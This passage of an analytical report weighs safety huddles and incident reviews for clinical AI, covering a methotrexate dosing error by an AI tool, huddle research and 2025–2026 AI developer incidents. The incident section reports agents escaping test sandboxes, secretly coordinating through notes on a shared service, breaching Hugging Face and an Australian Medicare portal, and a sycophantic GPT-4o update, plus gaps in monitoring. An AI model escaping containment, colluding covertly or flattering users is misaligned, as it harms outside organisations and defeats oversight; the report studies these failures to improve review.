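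| AI tool or model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| User role | Primary care doctor |
| Clinical context | Medication refill |
| Prompt or input | Woman of 54 with rheumatoid arthritis. Outside records list 10 mg with no schedule. Her pill bottle says daily. Blood tests are normal. |
| Model output | Refill 10 mg daily with folic acid, continue routine monitoring, repeat blood tests in six weeks |
| Expected safe output | Identify daily dosing as a dangerous error, warn of poisoning and advise checking before any refill |
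| Observed failure | The model accepted the daily dose |
| Potential harm | Severe poisoning, with low blood counts, liver damage, infection or death |
| Supporting literature | Three published references |

If the intended dose was 10 mg a week, the patient would take seven times too much, and the first follow-up test would come after six weeks of it. The reviewers classified the event as follows:

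| Part | Classification |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records from another clinic, and a bottle labelled "daily" |
| Mechanism | The model deferred to a wrong outside source and did not recognise a well-known danger |
| Clinical pathway | An unsafe recommendation that could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it |
| Corrective action | An automatic check of methotrexate frequency, a step to verify the patient's medication, a warning when records are incomplete, pharmacist review of risky refills, and monitoring of similar refills |

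The automatic check is probably the strongest of these corrections because it is a fixed rule in the software, such as "stop any daily methotrexate prescription for arthritis", and works the same way whatever the model writes. Better instructions for the model would be weaker. Mui and colleagues had already instructed it to name any missing information that its recommendation depended on, and it still did not mention the missing schedule.

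A fixed rule covers only the danger it was written for. A methotrexate rule would not stop the error in the framework's second case, where the model recommends an antibiotic that can cause bleeding in a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. Pharmacist review covers more drugs, but it takes more time and depends on the pharmacist's attention. The hospital therefore has good reason to use both.

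The worked case ends with a list of corrections that has no owners or deadlines. To complete the correction, a real hospital would also search for other patients with daily methotrexate refills since the tool's launch and call them that day. It would then run the original case through the tool many times, with small changes in wording, and confirm that the automatic check stopped every unsafe refill. Finally, it would tell the doctor who reported the error what had changed.

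### How far the framework has been tested

Two clinicians classified the methotrexate case and four others, and agreed on all four parts each time (20 out of 20). The paper lists them as SB and PM, the initials of two of its authors, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui. Both also worked on the method, so they presumably shared an understanding of the categories that reviewers elsewhere would lack.

Twenty agreements are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two reviewers who disagreed on 14% of classifications in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing 20 times in a row. That calculation assumes the 20 classifications are independent, but reviewers who agree on the mechanism of a case will probably agree on the correction too. If we count the five cases instead, reviewers who disagreed on 45% of cases in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all five.

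The cases were also easy to classify because all five were invented medication recommendations, each with a known right answer and a complete record of the input and output. Real reviews may concern an alert that never arrived, an agent that changed bookings or a note whose audio the hospital has deleted. The form also has questions about what the AI did wrong and what harm could follow, which leave reviewers less to disagree about.

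The test shows that people can fill in the form and apply the categories, but no hospital carried out any of the corrections, so it does not show that reviews prevent harm. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs testing across hospitals, tools and reviewers. They also warn that reviews may do no more than describe failures unless the review group has enough power. The group should be independent of the AI's developers and vendors, report to the hospital's safety or quality committee, and be able to assign corrections across departments. It also needs a defined threshold for involving senior leaders or a regulator.

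### Which problems deserve a case review

The framework covers any harm or near miss that involves AI output, even from a chatbot that the hospital has not approved. This is a sensible definition of which cases are eligible for review, but it is too broad to use for choosing among them. If six people meet for an hour and an investigator spends a full day preparing, each review takes about 14 hours of work. A hospital with 30 important corrections to AI notes every day can review very few of them.

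A case review is probably worth that time in these situations:

- A patient came to serious harm, or escaped it only because someone happened to notice.
- The same failure returned after the hospital had closed it.
- An AI agent did something that its permissions should have prevented.
- Monitoring should have caught the failure and didn't.
- Several departments or the vendor contributed, and they disagree about the cause.

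Online services also decide beforehand which failures require a postmortem, so it is harder to skip the postmortem for an embarrassing failure. The hospital could review one randomly chosen routine near miss each month. If these cases often turn out to be serious, the triage ratings are too low.

### Measures of follow-through

Counts of meetings and reports don't show whether anyone corrected a problem. *Creating a Process for the Implementation of Tiered Huddles*, by Merchant, O'Neal and colleagues, gives a more useful count of problems found and addressed during a 12-week pilot at a veterans' health system in Connecticut. Staff held 81 of 120 possible huddles. The results table lists seven problems, of which staff addressed six and escalated two. The accompanying text gives the seven problems and two escalations as figures per service, so the totals are unclear, but readers can still compare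 the problems found with those addressed.

For AI problems, three measures would cover most of what a hospital needs to know:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age of open items | Days since the report, for the median open item and the oldest | An average of closed items leaves out the ones that nobody finishes |
| Share closed on time | Items closed by their original deadline, divided by all items due in that period | Owners can extend deadlines or close items too early |
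| Recurrence | The same failure after closure, per 1,000 uses of the tool | Reports may fall because staff have stopped reporting |

Suppose five items have been open for 2, 3, 5, 6 and 94 days. The median of 5 days looks healthy, so the chair also needs to see the age of the oldest item. Now suppose ten items were due in October, and their owners closed seven on time and one late, with two still open. The share closed on time is 70%, but if the hospital excluded the two open items, it would get 88% and might not notice that they were overdue.

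Any measure of recurrence has to account for how much the tool is used. If an AI note-writing tool makes the same error four times in 2,000 notes before a correction and four times in 8,000 notes afterwards, the count hasn't changed, but the rate has fallen by three-quarters. Duke Health's dashboards adjust their counts for use, and leaders can view them by severity, tool and location.

Any of these measures can lead people to close an item before solving the problem, especially if managers criticise late closures. At Davis-Besse, staff closed the report on the acid deposits partly because of a false assumption. Someone other than the owner should therefore confirm each closure. That person could also check each month that the corrections for five closed items are still in place, since a later update may have removed them.

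## Whether hospital huddles reduce harm

Hospital huddles reveal many problems, and nurses usually say that teamwork improves after huddles start. It is much less certain that fewer patients come to harm. Few studies have measured harm, and in several of those the hospital changed other things at the same time. None of the studies tested a huddle about AI.

| Outcome | What researchers usually measure | Strength of the evidence |
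|---|---|---|
| Problems brought to light | Concerns raised, incident reports | Good evidence that staff raise many problems, weaker evidence that these would otherwise have stayed hidden |
| Teamwork and safety culture | Staff surveys | Moderate for nurses, weak for doctors |
| Care process | Missed tasks, use of safe procedures | One small randomised study, and weaker studies without a control group |
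| Harm | Emergency transfers, injuries, serious safety events | Weak, because most results come from before-and-after comparisons |

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Most researchers have compared the same wards before and after huddles began. Chang and colleagues summarise a 2020 systematic review of 24 studies, mostly of this kind. Only two had a control group. The results for huddles on single wards were generally positive, and 11 of the 12 ward studies that fully reported their statistical tests found a significant improvement in at least one outcome. Good evidence on hospital-wide huddles was only beginning to appear.

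A study that measures many outcomes has a good chance of finding an apparent effect even if huddles do nothing. With nine independent outcomes and a 5% risk of a false positive for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). Chance alone would not produce 11 successes out of 12, but hospitals are also more likely to write up projects that went well.

A broader review from 2021 found that huddles had spread to many kinds of health care, but that knowledge of their effects remained fragmented. *Pragmatic, quasi-experimental, pseudo-randomized clinical trial to assess the impact of patient safety* reports that a later review found that huddles reduce falls, readmissions and the length of hospital stays. Reviews can make an estimate more precise by combining studies, but they cannot remove a bias that most of the studies share.

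The same article shows how that bias arises, using the example of a Norwegian hospital that installed electronic safety monitors in some parts of its orthopaedic department. Staff began to check patients' drug lists more often both in those parts and in the parts without monitors. In a before-and-after study of only the parts with monitors, the increase would have looked like an effect of the monitors, even though it was happening anyway.

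Hospitals also tend to start huddles after a bad period. Suppose a ward averages 20 falls a year, has 28 in one year by bad luck, and then introduces huddles. The next year's total will probably be near 20 even if the huddles have no effect, and the ward will report a reduction of about 29%.

### What a rise in reports can mean

Staff do raise problems at huddles, such as the 245 concerns about the Texas hospital's records system. A change in the number of problems they raise is harder to interpret.

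Bassett Medical Center in Cooperstown, New York, started a daily huddle for the leaders of 31 departments after staff began reporting fewer incidents. According to Relias Media's *Safety Huddles Produce Results If They Are Controlled and Monitored*, incident reports rose by 51% in the first year, near-miss reports rose by 86%, and participants raised more than 1,500 issues. The hospital considered these results a success.

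A rise like Bassett's has at least three possible explanations. Suppose a hospital has 100 harmful events a month and staff report half of them. After huddles begin, monthly reports rise from 50 to 75.

| Explanation | Harmful events after huddles began | Where the 75 reports come from |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection | 90 | Staff report 75 of the 90 events |
| More harm | 150 | Staff still report half of the events |
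| Mere compliance | 100 | Staff report 50 events, and file 25 reports on trivial matters because managers expect them |

The number of reports is the same in all three rows, but harm fell by 10% in the first, rose by 50% in the second and stayed the same in the third. Bassett recorded attendance and gave certificates for good catches, so compliance may account for part of its increase in reports. The same doubt applies to the health system whose staff filed about 778 more reports a month after tiered huddles began.

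Managers often welcome a faster rise in near-miss reports than in other reports, because it suggests that staff are catching errors earlier. Bassett's percentages don't establish that this happened. They also don't show whether other reports rose or fell, because the article doesn't give the share of all reports that were near misses beforehand. Other reports must have risen by about 36% if that share was 30%, but fallen by about 31% if it was 70%.

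The best way to tell the explanations apart is to measure harm without relying on reports. Reviewers can read a random sample of patient records from before and after the change, ideally without knowing which period each record comes from. In the example, they would find evidence of 90, 150 or 100 harmful events, depending on which explanation is correct. A hospital can also track events that are hard to overlook, such as emergency transfers to intensive care. It can check how many reports led to a correction to detect mere compliance.

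Bassett's huddles revealed a rise in incidents where a patient's behaviour was escalating towards violence. The hospital strengthened its programme for calming such situations and says the incidents have since fallen by 60%. This is a plausible example of a huddle leading to a useful correction, although the number of incidents was unusually high when the hospital acted and might have fallen anyway.

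A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. At the children's hospital in the 2026 study by Chang and colleagues, staff raised an average of 6.0 concerns a day at first and 1.7 after four months, but the number then rose again. The wards had about the same number of patients throughout the year, so having fewer patients doesn't explain the drop. Staff may have solved the easy problems or become used to the rest. The study had no control group or figures from before the huddles, and Chang and colleagues warn against reading the drop as an improvement in safety.

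Moraes, Almeida and Carvalho (2024), in *Patient safety culture assessment before and after safety huddle implementation*, surveyed the same 176 staff at a Brazilian hospital before and after five months of weekday huddles. The number who gave the hospital the top rating for safety rose from 43 to 77, while the number who said they had reported any adverse events fell from 56 to 35.

Moraes and colleagues link low reporting to a fear of punishment, but in their survey, staff views of how the hospital responded to errors also improved greatly. Chang and colleagues, who cite the study, count the change in reporting as an improvement. There is no independent measure of harm to show which interpretation is right.

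### Fidelity in the Yorkshire huddles

Before asking whether huddles work, researchers need to know whether wards held them as planned. *Fidelity and the impact of patient safety huddles on teamwork* (Lamming, Montague and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a project to introduce daily huddles in five hospitals in Yorkshire and the Humber, in northern England. The organisers had hoped to include 136 wards, but closures, mergers and exclusions left 92.

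The researchers considered huddles embedded once a ward had held 15 in less than 21 days. Staff on 75 wards reported reaching this point, but observers confirmed it on only 64. Wards took 19.6 weeks on average, with a range of 1 to 86 weeks. The study in Seoul lasted only 12 weeks, so some short studies may test huddles that staff are still learning to run.

The organisers had defined a huddle by nine features. Observers watched 66 huddles on the 64 wards and recorded which features were present:

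| Feature | Huddles with this feature (of 66) |
|---|---|
| People could speak without judgement or fear | 64 |
| Staff discussed who was at risk that day and what to do | 63 |
| It lasted no more than 15 minutes | 61 |
| It took place at the usual time and place | 53 |
| The leader asked for any other concerns | 37 |
| Staff discussed any harm since the last huddle | 23 |
| Staff reviewed the number of days since the last harm | 18 |
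| The most senior clinician led it | 6 |
| Staff reviewed a run chart, a graph of the ward's results over time | 0 |

The average fidelity score was 4.9 out of 9. Most wards discussed the day ahead but not what had already gone wrong, so the huddles worked mainly as planning meetings. The high score for speaking without fear is less certain than the others because an observer cannot see a concern that someone decided not to mention.

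Lamming and colleagues suggest that some features may be unnecessary, because staff survey results improved without them. They add that people may even have found it easier to speak without senior clinicians there. The organisers later dropped the run chart from their definition and required only that the leader be a "credible" health professional.

Removing the features that staff skip may be sensible, but the researchers did not test whether wards with more of the features did better. A hospital that does this will raise its fidelity score without changing its huddles. It may also remove the feature that would have shown whether falls or infections were becoming less common.

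*Sustaining the commitment to patient safety huddles* is based on interviews, focus groups and unannounced visits to eight wards in a British hospital. It attributes the survival of the wards' huddles to committed leaders, a shared belief in the purpose, regular celebration of success and a willingness to adapt the format. Adapting a huddle may therefore help keep it going but also make it less faithful to the original design. Hospitals could address this by deciding in advance which features staff may change.

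### Teamwork and safety culture

Staff in the Yorkshire project answered the same survey before and after huddles became routine. Average scores rose on 26 of 27 questions about teamwork and safety. On a five-point scale, the overall rating of ward safety rose from 3.81 to 4.03, and agreement that it was easy to learn from others' errors rose from 3.67 to 3.92. Agreement that briefings were common rose from 4.10 to 4.38, but this mostly confirms that the huddles took place.

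Doctors were the only group whose rating of the ward's safety did not improve. They move between wards more than nurses do and may have noticed less of the change. Lamming and colleagues also wonder whether doctors would have been more convinced by run charts and other data on past harm. A simpler explanation is that a small improvement among doctors may have gone undetected, because only 202 of the responses came from doctors, compared with 1,149 from nurses.

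The survey gives moderate support at best. It had no control group, and the people who answered the second survey were not necessarily those who answered the first. The researchers could not calculate a response rate. Other improvement projects were running in the same hospitals, and some wards took the first survey after their huddles had begun. The project aimed to reduce harm such as falls, but the published evaluation of fidelity and teamwork does not measure harm.

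Results from other countries are similar for nurses. Lee and colleagues found improvements in Seoul, including in organisational learning, and most measures of safety culture improved at the Brazilian hospital. Doctors were again mostly absent in Brazil, attending on 15 of 105 days, while someone from the nursing team attended every time.

A randomised trial in primary care was less encouraging. Branda, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) set out its plan in *Optimizing huddle engagement through leadership and problem-solving within primary care*. The trial compared 16 clinic teams that continued as usual with 13 whose leaders attended a full day of training on how to run huddles, followed by coaching calls every two weeks and two visits from a coach.

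The training had no clear effect on how well the teams developed. Team members' trust in one another's competence and reliability may have improved slightly, but psychological safety may have worsened slightly (difference −0.19, 95% confidence interval −0.38 to 0.00). Patient satisfaction did not differ, and the results for quality of care were mixed.

The trial tested extra training for leaders, so it does not show that huddles are ineffective. Among the trained teams, those that followed the programme more closely had better coordination and learned more. The programme may work when people follow it, but teams that already worked well together may also have found it easier to follow. Randomisation cannot separate these explanations because teams were not randomly assigned to follow the programme more or less closely.

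### Missed nursing care in ten wards

The strongest evidence on everyday care comes from *Proactive huddles to reduce missed nursing care*, which randomly assigned five wards of an Israeli hospital to hold huddles for three months and five to carry on as usual. Each of the 180 nurses who completed the study rated how often 22 tasks had been missed, from 1 (rarely) to 4 (always), at the end of three shifts before that period and three shifts after it.

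| Measure | Wards with huddles | Wards without huddles | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed care (1 to 4) | 1.59 to 1.49 | 1.59 to 1.62 | −0.13 |
| Coordination among nurses (1 to 7) | 5.14 to 5.34 | 5.14 to 5.19 | +0.15 |
| Situation awareness (0 to 1) | 0.10 to 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.19 | +0.13 |

Situation awareness rose by 0.21 in the wards with huddles, but it also rose by 0.08 in the control wards, perhaps because answering questions about missed care made nurses think about it. Without the control wards, the researchers would have credited the huddles with all of the 0.21.

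The reduction in missed care was small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. Huddles are meant to prevent missed care by letting nurses offer to take on tasks that a colleague has no time for, such as changing a dressing. The wards held 604 huddles, 87% of the planned number, so poor attendance or frequent cancellation is unlikely to explain the small effect.

The study also tested whether huddles help by improving situation awareness or coordination. If either explained the benefit, the estimated effect of huddles should shrink once the analysis accounts for it. The estimate stayed at 0.123 when the researchers accounted for awareness but fell to 0.105 when they accounted for coordination, which suggests that coordination explains roughly 15% of the effect.

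This is some evidence that huddles work through relationships, but most of the effect remains unexplained. Nurses' workload rose during the study, so they may have known what needed doing but lacked the time. The same nurses rated both coordination and missed care, so a general change in mood could have affected both ratings.

The main weakness is that the nurses reported missed care themselves. They knew whether their ward held huddles, and those who attended repeatedly heard that missed care was the problem to solve. Some may have reported less of it because they felt they ought to have improved. Others may have become better at noticing missed tasks, which would hide part of a real benefit. The researchers cite earlier evidence that nurses' ratings of themselves agree with those of their peers, but colleagues on the same ward may share a bias. Records of when staff gave drugs or turned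 patients would be a better check.

The number of wards matters too, because nurses on the same ward share a manager, patients and habits. The study had 180 nurses but only ten wards. There are 252 ways to divide ten wards into two groups of five. Even if every ward with huddles had improved more than every ward without them, a separation that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance in 2 of the 252 divisions, or 0.8%.

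The study reports a probability below 0.1%. Its statistical model accounts for repeated answers from the same nurse but not for similarities between nurses on the same ward, so the study probably overstates how certain the result is. Only nurses attended the huddles, and the researchers did not check whether the benefit lasted. The result is encouraging for nursing teams but is little evidence about meetings where nurses, doctors and engineers work together.

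A 2026 study from Cairo found much larger changes with a weaker design. Abdel Wahab and colleagues gave 82 nurses 12 hours of training in huddles and patient safety. Observers checked whether the nurses followed safe procedures. The share who met the standard rose from 50% before the training to 100% after it, then fell to 75.6% some months later.

The study had no control group, the observers knew which phase they were observing, and the nurses knew that someone would be watching. The training also taught many of the procedures that the observers checked. The result is therefore better evidence about the training than about huddles, and the partial decline suggests that hospitals would need refresher training.

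### Harm to patients

Some of the most promising results on harm come from Cincinnati Children's Hospital. *Improving situation awareness to reduce unrecognized clinical deterioration and serious safety events* (Brady, Muething and Kotagal, 2013) describes how the hospital tried to notice sooner when a child was getting worse. Staff identified children at risk in advance and discussed them at frequent multidisciplinary huddles. Transfers to intensive care after staff had missed a child's decline fell by almost 50%.

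This kind of outcome is much closer to harm than a survey score is. *Comparing two proximal measures of unrecognized clinical deterioration in children* defines a similar event, the emergency transfer, as a transfer to intensive care in which the child needs a breathing tube, drugs that support the heart, or at least three rapid doses of fluid, either beforehand or within an hour of arrival. These children are more likely to die in hospital than children whose transfers are less urgent. Because the treatments are recorded, the count also depends less on whether staff choose to report the event.

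The huddles were only one of several overlapping changes the hospital introduced. Identifying high-risk children earlier might have helped even without a meeting. A hospital in Memphis later adapted the system, and *Watcher Initiative Decreases Unsafe Transfers to a Higher Level of Care* (Smith, Chumpia and colleagues, 2016) also reports fewer such transfers there. This makes it less likely that Cincinnati's result was luck, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the huddles.

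*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events* reports that after a hospital introduced huddles and other changes in stages from July 2023, its rate of serious safety events fell from 1.8 per 10,000 patient days to zero between June 2024 and January 2025. (The text gives the starting rate as 1.6.) Staff documented about seven huddles a month, far fewer than one a day.

A period with no events is less convincing evidence of improvement when events are rare. The children's hospital that Chang and colleagues studied had about 1,500 patient days a month and four serious safety events in a year. At a rate of 1.8 per 10,000 patient days, a hospital of that size would average about two events in eight months, and would have none in about 12% of eight-month periods by chance. A larger hospital with the same rate would be less likely to have such a long gap by chance, so readers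 need the number of patient days as well as the rate.

Researchers in Toronto have tried to test the effect on harm more rigorously, beginning with a seven-month trial of weekly huddles for doctors in one rehabilitation programme. UHN, the hospital network that ran the trial, says that preventable harm incidents fell by a third and that each huddle led to three actions on average, but its account does not mention a control group.

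The team then planned a larger randomised trial at four hospitals over 19 months, described in *Protocol for a stepped wedge cluster randomized quality improvement*. Huddles would begin in different places at different times, in a random order. Places that had not yet started would serve as controls for those that had, which helps separate the effect of huddles from changes happening everywhere. The researchers also planned to look for adverse events in randomly selected patient records, so that a change in how often staff report problems would not distort the result. The results, published in September 2025, could strengthen or weaken the case made by the less rigorous studies.

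Few hospitals could run such a test alone. Lamming and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8% of patients in the UK's National Health Service experience an adverse event. Suppose huddles reduced this to 6%, a worthwhile improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, reviewers would need to read about 2,550 records from before the huddles and as many from after. At 50 records a month, each set would take more than four years. AI tools presumably cause only a small share of adverse events, so a hospital would need even more records to show that reviewing those tools had reduced harm.

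## What recent AI incidents show about regular review

The hospital studies cannot show whether regular reviews would help with AI. AI developers sometimes publish accounts of their failures, with dates and details of which staff knew about a problem before the company acted. The table compares five incidents at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| Incident | Where it arose | Onset | Detection | Containment | Disclosure |
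|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Ordinary use | 24 April | 27 April | About 29 April | Between 28 April and 2 May |
| Three bugs in Claude, 2025 | Ordinary use | 5, 25 and 26 August | Late August | 2 to 18 September | By 9 September |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Training, then testing | 26 May (first unauthorised internet access), 11 July (breach) | Late May by one team, 19–20 July by the security staff | From 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public |
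| Australian Medicare files, 2026 | Testing | 18 June | By 12 August | 15 September | 10 September to the agency, late September to the public |
| Anthropic's three breaches, 2026 | Testing in an outside company's environment | April (the earliest) | On or after 23 July | Not stated | 30 July |

Only the two incidents from 2025 arose in ordinary use. The other three happened while the companies were training or testing models with some safeguards switched off, although the models got into real outside systems. These three are therefore less direct evidence for a hospital that uses a finished product.

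Incidents can't be rerun to test whether a regular review would have shortened any of these delays, so the sections below label conclusions about this as judgements.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early results over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was behaving badly. They changed its instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

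Some expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against these results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

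The trial with users was a poor check for this fault, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. A bigger trial of the same kind would probably have produced equally favourable results.

A regular review would probably have saved little time after the release, because staff were already checking the model every day. It would probably not have stopped the release either, because the people who made the decision already knew about the testers' doubts. A rule might have helped more, for example one that delays a release until someone has turned an expert's unexplained worry into a test. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days of extra testing would have been worth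 the delay.

Similarly, OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the measurements look good.

### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs Claude. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads traffic across its servers that unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong type. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

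The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. To see why, consider an invented example in which users give a thumbs-down to 2% of normal answers and 10% of faulty ones. If 0.8% of answers are faulty, the overall thumbs-down rate rises only from 2% to about 2.06%. If 16% are faulty, it rises to about 3.3%, which is much easier to notice.

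Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The symptoms also differed between models and platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic change made that day.

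Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and released the first corrections between 2 and 4 September. It posted a public notice by 9 September, which *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes. It published the full account on 17 September.

Regular review looks more useful in this incident than in the other four. Someone who had read the complaints could have compared dates with someone who had a list of recent changes. This might have saved several of the six days between the traffic change and the correction on 4 September. A review would probably not have helped much before 29 August, while the fault was still rare. Even after that, the team might have left the traffic change off the list because it seemed routine, and a large company may make too many changes to go through in a short meeting.

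A review meeting would have helped less with the third fault. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for an earlier problem. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a different fault that nobody knew about. Colleagues at a review would probably also have believed the cause was fixed. Repeating the original tests might not have revealed the hidden fault either, because it appeared only under certain conditions and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

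### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
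| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service | The reports name nobody |
| Late May | Agents exchanged more notes and reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw an agent use the message board, and some of the internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a cybersecurity test | On-call staff traced it to agents using the service as a message board, and advised that the test could continue |
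| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the service unavailable, and OpenAI opened a security incident | The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed after repairs | The same leaders, still without that knowledge |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The reports name nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer |
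| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the breach | Security staff, then executives |

OpenAI stopped the test soon after it began investigating the alert, and disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). By 25 July it had stopped all work with the model mainly responsible.

The first unauthorised internet access was on 26 May, 46 days before the breach began. Detection came in late May, so most of the delay was in escalation. Before the breach, one team saw the early signs, the on-call staff saw the June alert and the response leaders saw the July outage. As at Davis-Besse, people treated related symptoms as separate problems.

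In our judgement, a weekly review might have prevented the breach. It would have met about six times between 26 May and 7 July. If all three groups had attended, they could plausibly have connected the signs before the tests resumed, because the signs all involved the same software service. But the on-call staff already knew about the message board on 27 June and did not think it was a reason to stop, and the rest of the group might have agreed. The group might also have trusted the repairs, which the agents got around within about a day of the tests resuming.

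OpenAI does not explain why the team's observation in May went no further. Perhaps the team did not think it was important, or told someone who took no action, or felt unable to raise it. A meeting would help most in the first case, because people from other teams might recognise what the observation meant. In the last case, it would help only if people felt safe to speak.

### The Australian Medicare files

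On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent opened non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent saw patients' records.

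OpenAI's security team found the breach only later, while searching billions of past runs, and had documented it by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. It sent an email at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September to an inbox where the public can report security problems.

The agency's security team found the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday during what it calls a daily sweep of the inbox. The email had been there for about 35 hours, so either Thursday's sweep missed it or the sweeps were more than a day apart. The team started checking the claim on Monday and took the portal offline on Tuesday evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on Saturday 19 September.

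Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he gave another reason for the delay, that staff thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people.

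In my judgement, a meeting could not have shortened the first 55 days, because nobody had noticed anything to report. But a weekly review would have met about four times in the next 29 days, and a lawyer or a member of the public policy staff could have asked each time whether Australia knew yet. That might have cut the 29-day delay to a week or two. The security team could still have replied each week that it needed more facts, so a fixed deadline would be more reliable than the meeting alone.

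Kwon said that OpenAI now informs the affected organisation even if it does not fully understand what happened. When it found another breach, in New South Wales, it told the state government within 48 hours.

### Anthropic's breaches from April to July

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in an outside company's environment. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

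The earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began searching its records of past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have found the incidents.

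According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had spent the spring improving its security and its monitoring of agents but had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most of the others, software checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

A small random sample is unlikely to include a very rare breach. If three records out of many millions show a breach, and software checks a random 1% of all the records, the chance of checking at least one of the three is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

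In our judgement, an ordinary round of reports would not have found these breaches, because nobody had noticed them. A review might have helped if reviewers had asked, perhaps once a month, where the company's safeguards were not running. OpenAI had a similar gap. It monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

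Anthropic had another such gap in everyday work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with building biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A list of every place where people use a model, showing which ones lack a safeguard, could have revealed all three gaps. Someone would have to keep the list complete, and staff may forget to include tests that a partner runs.

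The search that began on 23 July also suggests that AI reviewers could ask at each meeting what other organisations have disclosed since the last one, and whether the same could have happened in their own organisation. Screening committees at nuclear plants may similarly discuss events from other plants. Anthropic found its breaches within a week of asking whether it had had similar incidents, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching after its own disclosure.

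### What the developers say they changed

Most of the changes announced in 2026 are technical. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The software is meant to alert staff to dangerous behaviour within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

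OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. In August it said it had paused some training of models intended for release while it improved its security. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that an alarm now goes off if a model in training contacts the internet in a way it shouldn't. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is checking its tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

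Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. It then built software that can block an agent's attempt to escape a test, end the task and alert a person. It asks outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and that the task is possible, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules. In a September follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour, and said it had added new tests.

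None of these accounts describes a short, scheduled meeting at which people from several disciplines report problems. The table lists the closest arrangements.

| Arrangement | How often | Who takes part | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Not stated | Safety leaders from several parts of the company | Makes recommendations to the company's leaders |
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Not stated | Not stated | Oversees safety and security independently of management |
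| OpenAI's response to severe alerts | After an alert, at any hour | Security, safety and research staff | Can end the run |
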